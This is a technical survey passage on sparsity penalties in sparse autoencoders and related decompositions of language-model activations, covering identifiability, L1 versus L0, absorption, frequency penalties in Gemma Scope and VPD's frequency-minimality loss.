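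The effective learning rate explains why decay helps a model that isn't overfitting, and why the length of the weight vector matters. It doesn't explain why the penalty should square the weights, because anything else that controls their length, or a suitable learning-rate schedule, could have the same effect. The averaging account addresses only the coefficient, and requires one tuned run to find the best averaging time. When data are scarce, overfitting is again a reason to penalise the weights, but the designer still has to use validation error to choose λ. The low-rank argument explains what squaring the weights does where matrices multiply directly, but it justifies the squares only if the designer has a reason to want low rank.

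## Sparsity penalties

Researchers can measure whether weight decay helps by testing a network's predictions on new examples, even if they disagree about why it works. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder can't be tested this way, because it normally makes reconstruction worse and helps define which directions count as features. Justifying it therefore requires showing that it picks out the right directions.

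A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary is usually considered right if it contains the directions that a language model uses to represent concepts. This standard assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that each activation is a sum of the few directions that apply. For the word "Canada", *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

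Sparse dictionaries come from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained one on patches of natural photographs, and its entries resembled short edges at different angles, like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They could therefore compare their dictionary with independent measurements of those cells. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) relies more on theorems about when sparsity allows only one possible dictionary.

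### When sparsity determines the dictionary

Suppose an activation is exactly x = Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z lists the values of the latents. Fit alone can't determine D, because for any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR and the values R⁻¹z give the same activations. But R⁻¹z usually has many more non-zero entries than z, so requiring sparsity rules out most of the alternatives.

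If two features point along the axes of a plane and only one is active at a time, the data lie on two lines, and a dictionary that reconstructs every point with a single latent must contain both feature directions. If both features are always active, with positive strengths that vary freely, the points fill a quadrant, and any two directions that enclose the quadrant reconstruct the points equally well with two latents.

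A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to trivial changes, such as the order of its entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit recovers the original dictionary and coefficients, so the guarantee comes from the sparsity limit. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proved that if the coefficients are random and sparse enough, a number of samples proportional to n log n determines the decomposition with high probability, where n is the dimension of the data. It also gave an efficient algorithm.

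That algorithm is for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, but an SAE has many more directions than dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends identifiability to this case, even when the number of features is unknown, but one of its conditions is a limit on how many features each activation contains.

Knowing the dictionary doesn't always determine which latents are active. If it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the point (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also the first direction plus √2 times the third. Both descriptions use two latents. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a description with k active latents is the only one that sparse if

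$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

where μ, the mutual coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a public SAE for GPT-2 that represents activations of 768 numbers using 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. For any 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.036, so this guarantee covers at most 14 active latents. Weaker guarantees cover more active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2018 result that the true dictionary is still a local optimum when the number of active latents is of order 1/μ², which here is about 800 times an unstated constant. However, training may end at a different local optimum.

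The guarantees are strongest when features are extremely rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features in the limit where almost every activation contains only one. Outside that limit, it finds that SAEs can shrink features or lose them.

### Conditions that language models may break

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker definition of identifiability that researchers can test, because nobody can compare an SAE with a model's true features. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign. If the runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the true features, but both could still be wrong if they agree.

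Nelson and colleagues trace identifiability to four conditions:

- The reconstruction must be accurate. The GPT-2 SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, and some concepts may not be single directions at all. Joshua Engels and others found concepts that language models arrange in a circle.
- The data must cover the range of possible activations densely enough.
- Latents that are active together must have sufficiently distinct directions. In the classical version of this condition, the length of Dz must stay close to the length of z for every sparse z. No one can check every combination of 65 latents out of 25,000, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data produce.
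- Latents must occur in varied combinations. For each latent, two random activations must have some chance of sharing that latent and no other.

The last condition fails in language whenever one concept implies another. Every token for the word "short" starts with S, so any two activations that share the "short" feature also share the "starts with S" feature.

An SAE's encoder is another weakness. Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input, while an SAE multiplies the input by one matrix and applies a simple threshold or selection rule, so it may miss the sparsest description even when only one exists. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable latents. They modified a standard SAE, in part by allowing negative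 values, and obtained more consistent results between runs and lower reconstruction error.

### L1 as a surrogate for L0

These theorems concern the number of active latents, or the L0 norm. Early SAEs for language models penalized L1 instead, because a count has no useful gradient. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) describes the aim as the best reconstruction at a given L0, which makes L1 a surrogate for the intended penalty.

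Suppose one latent a should reconstruct a target of 1. With an L1 penalty, the objective is

$$\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\lambda|a|$$

Suppose the objective is ½(1 − a)² + λ|a|, where λ|a| is the L1 penalty. At λ = 0.2, the minimum is at a = 0.8. An L0 penalty instead adds λ whenever a is nonzero. The objective is then 0.2 at a = 1 and 0.5 at a = 0, so the minimum is at a = 1, and it moves to 0 when λ exceeds 0.5. L0 therefore never shrinks a to a value between 0 and 1, as L1 can.

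The loss of a fifth of the latent's value is called shrinkage. It does not increase sparsity, since one latent is active either way. The problem gets worse if L1 also has to remove noise. Suppose noise produces targets of up to 0.5 for features that are absent. L1 removes them all only if λ is at least 0.5, which reduces the real feature from 1 to 0.5 or less. L0 at λ = 0.2 removes every target below √(2λ), about 0.63, and leaves the real feature at 1.

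The L1 penalty also depends on how the SAE splits each latent's contribution between its value and the length of its direction. Halving the value and doubling the length halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so unless something else constrains the length, the penalty can approach zero while every latent stays active. Designers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1 or by multiplying each value by that length in the penalty. L0 doesn't need either fix because it counts active latents, which rescaling doesn't change.

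### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK

Gated SAEs keep L1 but reduce its side effects. One part of the encoder, the gate, selects which latents are active, and another part sets their values. L1 applies only to the gate's outputs before they are converted to on-or-off values. The drawback is that the objective needs another term, which trains those outputs to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Without it, nothing would train the gate to detect useful features. The goal is still a low L0, so the method changes only the surrogate.

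Gated sparse autoencoders (SAEs) removed shrinkage from the reconstructions. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Raters who didn't know which type of SAE each latent came from found the two types similarly interpretable. Gated SAEs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which includes L0 itself in the training objective. Each latent has a threshold, and values below it become zero while values above it stay unchanged. Moving a threshold slightly makes no difference for most inputs, so the ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. But the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly, because a few inputs lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. Rajamanoharan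 and colleagues estimate this average change from inputs within a narrow window around the threshold.

The objective therefore no longer contains a surrogate, but its gradient is now approximated, and the width of the window is a new setting. If the window is too narrow, the gradient estimates are noisy, and if it is too wide, they are biased. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and reconstructions at least as faithful as those of TopK SAEs. All three types were similarly interpretable.

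TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, which removes shrinkage but also changes the objective. Suppose one input contains one feature of strength 1 and another contains three features of strength 1. With half the squared error as the misfit, an L0 penalty with λ = 0.2 keeps all four features. TopK with k = 2 drops one of the three, even though the other input needs only one latent. The BatchTopK variant limits the total number of latents across a batch instead, so it can keep all four features when these two inputs form a batch.

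A network can also learn sparse codes without a sparsity penalty or a cap on the number of active latents. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) proved that two autoencoder objectives push latents towards being inactive, given suitable activation functions. One objective trains the autoencoder to remove noise from its input, and the other penalizes the latents' sensitivity to the input. Finding a sparse code is therefore weak evidence that the data consist of sparse features.

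### Counting the bits per token

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify sparsity by treating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the dictionary once and then the active latents for each token. They also require "independent additivity", meaning that someone can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. Without this requirement, minimising description length might favour a complicated decoder with shorter messages that nobody could interpret, so the choice of code rests partly on what people can understand.

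If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, a token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which latent is active. For the GPT-2 SAE with B = 7, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions have different reconstruction errors. They treat the raw activations as lossless, while the SAE explains 93% of the variance. Allowing the raw activations the same error would shorten their description considerably. If the 768 numbers were independent and Gaussian, the theoretical minimum for a 7% error would be ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per number, which is 1,470 bits per token. Correlated activations would need fewer. In practice, rounding each number to one of eight optimally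 chosen levels would take 2,304 bits per token and leave a 3.5% error.

The SAE's figure could also fall, because the order in which the sender lists the 65 latents is irrelevant and a code that omits it saves about 300 bits. Some latents are active more often than others, which allows further savings. The SAE may well be the shorter description, but comparing 1,405 bits with 5,376 doesn't establish this.

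The paper's other comparison is with an extremely sparse dictionary, with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 different tokens, so identifying the sequence takes 1,999 bits and the formula gives 2,006. The paper instead gives 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999. The formula's 2,006 is still higher than 1,405, but by much less.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on the MNIST digits. To hold the error constant, they kept only those with a mean squared error of about 0.015, then calculated how many bits their latents needed.

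| SAE | What dominates the length | What the latents look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many active latents | Sending the values | Small fragments of digits |
| Intermediate (shortest description) | Neither | Longer strokes that many digits share |
| Wide, few active latents | Saying which latents are active | Nearly whole digits, as if memorised |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a small image dataset, and found that the most interpretable dictionary had the shortest description. An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, would have favoured the wide SAEs, whose latents were close to copies of the training images. However, they judged the latents by eye and tested only this one dataset.

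The calculation also leaves out the dictionary, since the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for language models. The GPT-2 dictionary has 19 million numbers, which at 7 bits each add less than half a bit per token over 300 million tokens. The omission is harder to justify for 60,000 images of digits, where every thousand latents add about 65 bits per image if each of a latent's 784 numbers takes 5 bits. Including the dictionary would count further against wide dictionaries and might also move the optimum.

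The method doesn't remove the coefficient either. A complete code would include the reconstruction errors, so that misfit and penalty were both measured in bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead choose an error tolerance, and a different tolerance can select a different SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method also can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed width, because it requires the SAEs being compared to have nearly equal reconstruction error, and that error changes with L0.

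### Splitting and absorption

A latent for "mathematics" in one SAE may split into latents for "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger SAE trained on the same activations. This is called feature splitting. It is useful if the finer latents mark real distinctions, but an L0 penalty can reward it even when they don't.

Suppose two unrelated features, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and both. Both dictionaries reconstruct the features perfectly. The bit counts below follow the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues, who code each latent's on-or-off state separately.

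| Inputs containing both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (A and B strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

L0, which counts active features, always favours splitting, while description length favours it only when the features are strongly correlated. This is a reason to prefer description length to L0, although a frequent combination of features isn't necessarily a separate concept in the network.

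The failure is harder to notice when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which activated a different latent. The "short" latent's direction included a little of the "starts with S" direction, and the latent was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the usual latent would have.

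Removing the "short" latent's contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of that latent, removing the latent had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the more general feature. Someone who looked only at examples where the main latent was active would have wrongly concluded that it detected every word starting with S.

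Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child), present in 5% of inputs, occur only when another (the parent), present in 25%, also occurred. The SAE learned a latent for the parent that did not activate when the child was present, and a latent for the child that included the parent's direction.

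The next table gives the costs of the two dictionaries per input, with every direction of length 1 and the features at right angles.

| Dictionary | L0 | L1 | Bits, each latent coded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child as separate features | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Parent absorbed into the child's latent | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.01 |

All three measures favour absorption, so neither replacing L1 with L0 nor using this version of description length can prevent it. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that mentions the child only when the parent is active, which shortens the description of the separate features to 0.99 bits. This code favours the correct dictionary by a small margin, but only because its designer built in the possibility of a hierarchy.

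Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases in which a single latent takes over completely, so it probably underestimates the problem. Because its thresholds came from inspecting examples, the exact rates are less informative than the trend.

### When too few latents are active

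Even without hierarchies, an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong directions. Suppose feature a is always present at strength 1, and feature b accompanies it half the time, also at strength 1 and at right angles to a. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, a latent in the correct direction a has a mean squared error of 0.5, because it misses b half the time. Adding half of b to the latent's direction halves the error to 0.25, so the incorrect direction scores better under the objective.

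Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE recovered the features when its L0 was 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained a mixture of correlated features. This SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary at the same L0.

This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the type with the lowest curve. At an L0 below the true value, this comparison would lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that in this case the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so a better starting point wouldn't help. In a smaller experiment with an average of two active features, they started an SAE at the true dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and training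 moved it away from that dictionary.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents stayed correct. Starting with an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the features, but starting at 2 and raising it left many latents wrong. A suitable L0 was easier to reach with JumpReLU SAEs, since a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to 11.

For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions more alike. In the artificial data this measure was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks that used a few latents each. Many public SAEs have an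 L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures.

The evidence for a particular L0 is weaker. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. In first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues on the same model, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Those tests used a single latent for each letter and different SAEs, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the best L0 depends on what the latents are used for, which it would not if it were the true number of active features.

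### Independence between tokens

Another line of criticism accepts that a penalty can express a prior belief and asks whether this one fits language. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, start from the fact that an SAE adds up its penalty over tokens. In the Bayesian reading, a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of priors:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda\Omega(z_t)}$$

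The latents are therefore independent across positions and have the same distribution at each one, so the number of active latents should not tend to rise or fall as a text goes on.

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on activations from two language models and found two conflicts with the prior. The activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many independent ways they vary, increased steadily with position in the text. Neighbouring activations were also strongly related, and a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the next activation.

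The data can outweigh a mistaken prior, so an SAE may still learn the right latents. An SAE trained with a separate penalty for each token can still activate a "Harry Potter" latent throughout a chapter, and an L1 penalty allows more latents on tokens that need them. A mistaken prior matters most when the number of active latents is tightly limited. Lubana and colleagues prove that if this number is no larger than the number of directions in which nearby activations vary, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. A smooth path through the activations can then look like a series of unrelated features.

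Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each activation into a component that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a remainder described by a sparse code. The independence assumption therefore applies only to the new information at each token. In tests, the predictable component tracked changes of event in stories and reflected the correct parse of garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", whose opening words suggest the wrong structure. Existing SAEs had marked difficulty with these tasks. The tests support the new prior for structure that extends over time, which it was designed to capture, but they don't show that the sparse component finds the network's true features.

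### Charging for each dictionary entry

An ordinary sparsity penalty charges for using a latent on an input but makes no charge for having it in the dictionary. A larger dictionary can therefore offer a specialised latent for every common combination. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, study an objective with a second charge:

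$$\lVert X-DR\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{k,i}|R_{ki}|+\lambda_2\sum_k\max_i|R_{ki}|$$

Here X contains the data and R_{ki} is the value of dictionary entry k on example i. The last term penalizes each entry according to its largest value on any example, so an unused entry adds nothing.

Zhao and colleagues derive the objective as a MAP estimate. They assume that each value follows a Beta distribution on [0, 1] with density β(1 − R)^(β−1). They also assume that an entry is likely to count as active once its largest value exceeds a threshold. They set λ₁ = β − 1 and λ₂ = 1, and estimate β from the data after a short initial training period.

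The derivation is loose in three places. The negative logarithm of the Beta density contains −(β − 1) ln(1 − R), which is close to an L1 penalty only when R is small. The factor of ½ on the misfit is later dropped, although dropping it should double the other coefficients. The last term uses a maximum, which is easier to optimise, instead of the function that the prior gives, so the prior doesn't fix λ₂ at 1 for that term.

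Even so, a grid search on small image patches found that the best coefficients were 1.33 and 1.01, compared with predictions of 1.31 and 1.00. The method also reconstructed images better than earlier ones at comparable sparsity. The predictions are useful for this kind of data, but their success is weak evidence for the prior, given the changes along the way.

Description length also justifies a penalty on each dictionary entry. In the GPT-2 example, an entry has 768 numbers, which at 7 bits each add 5,376 bits to the message. Adding the entry shortens the message only if it saves more than that across all the tokens, which for a million tokens is about 0.005 bits per token. The penalty becomes negligible with enough data, so it would do little to prevent splitting in an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

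Both penalties disfavor rare features. With λ₂ = 1, the last term penalizes an entry that reaches a value of 1 on a single example as much as one that does so on a thousand examples, although the rare entry has far fewer chances to reduce the error. This is sensible for compressing images, where a pattern that occurs once may be noise. In a language model, the same penalty could remove a concept that the network uses rarely but reliably.

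## Penalties on how often a unit fires

A penalty for each dictionary entry discourages rare features the most. The opposite problem is latents that are active on a large share of inputs. Ordinary sparsity penalties limit how many latents are active on an input, not how often any one latent is active, so they do little to prevent this.

Picture a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, and a 1 wherever the latent is active. L0 is the number of 1s in a row. A latent's firing frequency f is the share of 1s in its column. Adding up the table by rows or by columns gives the same total, so

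$$\text{average } L_0=\sum_i f_i$$

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and an average L0 of 10. Every latent could be active on 1% of tokens, or 10 latents could each be active on half of all tokens, 500 on 1%, and the other 490 on none. An L0 penalty has the same value in both cases. TopK fixes how many latents are active on each token, but like an L0 penalty, it doesn't control how that activity is distributed across latents.

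A penalty that adds λ to the objective for each activation easily produces latents that fire often, because the amount added doesn't depend on how often the latent fires on other tokens. If a direction reduces the error by more than λ on half of all tokens, the objective is lowest when its latent fires on that half.

Some early sparse autoencoders controlled the columns instead. Their units had outputs between 0 and 1, and a penalty pulled each unit's mean activity ρ̂ towards a target ρ, such as 0.05:

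$$\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.05, the penalty is zero at a mean activity of 0.05 and 0.49 at 0.5. It is 0.15 at 0.001 but only 0.09 at 0.2, so a unit for a rare concept is penalized more than one that is active a fifth of the time. The penalty also doesn't ensure that few units are active on each input. If 100 units each have a mean activity of 0.05, five could be fully active on every input, or all 100 could be fully active on one input in twenty.

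### A quadratic penalty for JumpReLU

JumpReLU SAEs gave researchers a reason to look at the columns again. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and that such latents were harder to interpret. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to remove them by changing the sparsity penalty to

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(f_i+\frac{f_i^2}{f_0}\right)$$

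where each f is an estimate from the current training batch. The first part is the usual L0 penalty. The second is small for latents with frequencies well below f₀ and dominates for those well above it. The team chose f₀ so as to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens. JumpReLU makes this easy to train because, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, explain, a latent's frequency is just its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the same approximate gradient works for both.

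The team made the change because L0 determines only the mean of the frequencies, while a penalty meant to remove the latents that fire most often must also depend on how spread out the frequencies are. The team considered using Σfᵢ² alone, which for a given mean is lowest when all the frequencies are equal. But that penalty is too weak on very rare latents and leaves few latents at either extreme. Keeping the linear term avoids this. This reasoning doesn't require a square in particular, and the team chose it as arguably the simplest option.

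The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and hardly changed the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared well with Gated and TopK SAEs.

The team tested interpretability by having a language model explain each latent from examples, then use the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on other text. Simple averages of the scores showed no clear pattern. When the team weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new penalty usually scored better than standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The weighting makes sense because a simple average could be high even if an SAE had thousands of easily explained latents for particular pairs of words,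 while a few frequently active latents that nobody understands did nearly all the reconstruction.

The team was unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. It had not tested the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model, and it thought that frequently active latents might represent something real. The penalty might also just split a frequently active latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to understand. Such a split does lower the penalty. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens adds 3λ. Five latents with the same direction, each active on a different fifth of those tokens, add λ in total and reconstruct the activations equally well.

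Such a division wouldn't raise the weighted interpretability score by itself. The five pieces have the same combined weight as the original, so if they also score the same, the average doesn't change. The improvement therefore suggests that the penalty did more than divide the frequently firing latents, unless this kind of test just gives rarer latents higher scores. That is possible, since scores fell as frequency rose in SAEs at every level of sparsity.

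### An objection to the penalty

One reader of the team's results commented that the penalty didn't seem principled. Latents that fire often might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on almost every token, or parts of a multidimensional feature. Either would explain why they fire often and look meaningless individually. Splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features.

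The reader's main complaint was that it was unclear why the formula should depend on the spread of the frequencies as well as their mean, and why in this particular way. The standard sparsity penalty at least relates to the description length of the activations, which the reader considered a coherent quantity to minimise, though they suspected it was the wrong one. The reader added that the team's own conclusions had already covered these points.

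A member of the team agreed that something like this could well be happening and described the penalty as a proof of concept. But they distinguished ad hoc definitions from ad hoc training procedures, which they said have a long record of success in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted this, but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what people care about.

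### Opposite pairs in a stable subspace

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, supports the reader's guess. It reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. Since an SAE's latents are usually non-negative, it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity follows a standard normal distribution and each latent has a threshold of 1, each will be active on about 16% of tokens.

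The workshop abstract also compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. The busy latents differed between seeds but spanned the same subspace. This would be expected if the model used, for example, a plane on every token. Sparsity can't identify features that are always active, so the seed determines which pair of axes training finds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds a similar pattern among SAE latents in general. Latents that rarely reappear with a new seed are concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear.

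Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates busy latents that reflect nothing in the model. Using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they removed the subspace spanned by the busy latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no busy latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE learned busy latents again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of busy latents. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens were paired with another latent pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and this tendency held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Gemma.

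Sun and colleagues also found jobs for many of them:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- Some promote or suppress tokens with a given first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.
- Some affect how spread out the model's predictions are, by way of a normalisation layer, with little direct effect on which token it predicts.
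- Some seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. In one text, an opposite pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

For the last group, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a language model which of the pair's two concepts the new text matched. For the best pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the concepts came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. No fixed label would fit such a latent, so a low interpretability score doesn't show that the latent is meaningless.

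The case that frequently firing latents span a real subspace is stronger than the case that each latent is real, because individual directions can change with the random seed. Neither case justifies penalizing every latent that fires often. A model that relies on position in a sentence must represent it on every token, and a penalty that splits this information among rarer latents makes the dictionary less accurate.

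Google DeepMind's team nevertheless kept a frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, its next public collection of SAEs, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues made it secondary to a penalty that grows with the squared difference between L0, the number of features active on an input, and a target. The main penalty therefore controls how many features fire on each input, while the frequency penalty limits the features that fire most often. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models used the extra term, and it prevented high-frequency features from forming. This shows that the penalty works as intended, but not whether those features should have been prevented.

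### Two circuits in one subcomponent

VPD's frequency penalty has a different purpose. It addresses the problem that a single subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms.

Suppose circuits A and B both read direction v, but A writes direction u_A and B writes u_B, and A is important on some inputs and B on others. Their sum, (u_A + u_B)vᵀ, is a rank-one matrix, so VPD can treat both circuits as one subcomponent. That subcomponent is important whenever either circuit is. If the circuits are separate subcomponents, at least one is important on each of those same inputs, and sometimes both are. The importance-minimality loss adds up the importances on each input, so separating the circuits never lowers it.

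Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. A few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input along v was positive and the other when it was negative. They also point to a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, in which layers only 21 neurons wide implement 64 circuits, with one active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share an origin or a target, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. Without another term, VPD's objective would not favor 64 subcomponents over eight.

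For a batch of B texts with T tokens each, let s_c be the sum of |g|^p over all BT positions, where g is the causal importance of subcomponent c. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so s_c ends up close to the number of positions where c matters. The frequency-minimality loss is

$$\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The importance-minimality loss is the same expression without the logarithm. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 0.0002 and the frequency loss half that, so together the two terms are

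$$0.0002\times\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\left[1+\tfrac12\log_2(1+s_c)\right]$$

The bracketed expression is the penalty per use, and it rises with the number of uses. The table compares it with the penalty per use under plain L0 and under the quadratic penalty for SAEs, with f₀ = 0.1. VPD's batches had 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions.

| Firing frequency | L0 | Quadratic penalty | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
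| 0.1% | 1 | 1.01 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 8.0 |

The quadratic penalty hardly affects latents that fire less than 1% of the time and acts strongly on those that fire most often. VPD's logarithmic penalty is weaker on the most frequent subcomponents, but it acts across the whole range of frequencies. Halving a subcomponent's frequency lowers the penalty per use by about 0.5, except for subcomponents that matter only a few times per batch.

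If circuits A and B each matter on 512 positions in a batch and never on the same one, putting them in separate subcomponents lowers the combined penalty by 8%. Overlap reduces this gain, because both subcomponents count on positions where the network needs both circuits. With these coefficients, separation lowers the penalty only if the circuits overlap on fewer than about 76 of their 512 positions. The frequency coefficient therefore determines how often two circuits can occur together before a single subcomponent for both gives a lower penalty.

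A penalty of this kind might also split a single mechanism, as the quadratic penalty can split an SAE latent. VPD guards against this by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed. Suppose a mechanism doubles the input along v, and it is split into one subcomponent for legal texts and one for recipes. On legal texts, the first must double the input whether or not the second is present. Because recipes and legal texts both have inputs along v, this is possible only if the second has no effect at all. The mechanism therefore stays whole to the extent that training enforces the requirement. An SAE lacks this protection because its encoder can switch off one of the duplicate latents.

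### The precision argument

The two-circuits problem is a good reason for a penalty that grows faster than frequency, but many functions do that. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their choice was "largely motivated by empirical iteration". They also give a description-length argument for the logarithm.

Computers store a subcomponent's parameters with a limited number of bits, b, so each parameter is slightly wrong. The error δ shrinks in proportion to 2^(−b). Bushnaq and colleagues assume that it has no effect on positions where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that wherever the subcomponent matters, it moves the model's output away from the original by about aδⁿ, measured as a KL divergence. Here a is a constant and n is the leading order of the error, so n = 1 means that the damage is proportional to δ and n = 2 that it is proportional to δ². If the subcomponent matters on N positions,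 the total damage is Naδⁿ. Keeping this below a tolerance ε requires

$$b>\frac1n\log_2 N+K$$

where K collects the constants, including the tolerance. Every doubling of N therefore adds 1/n bits to each parameter.

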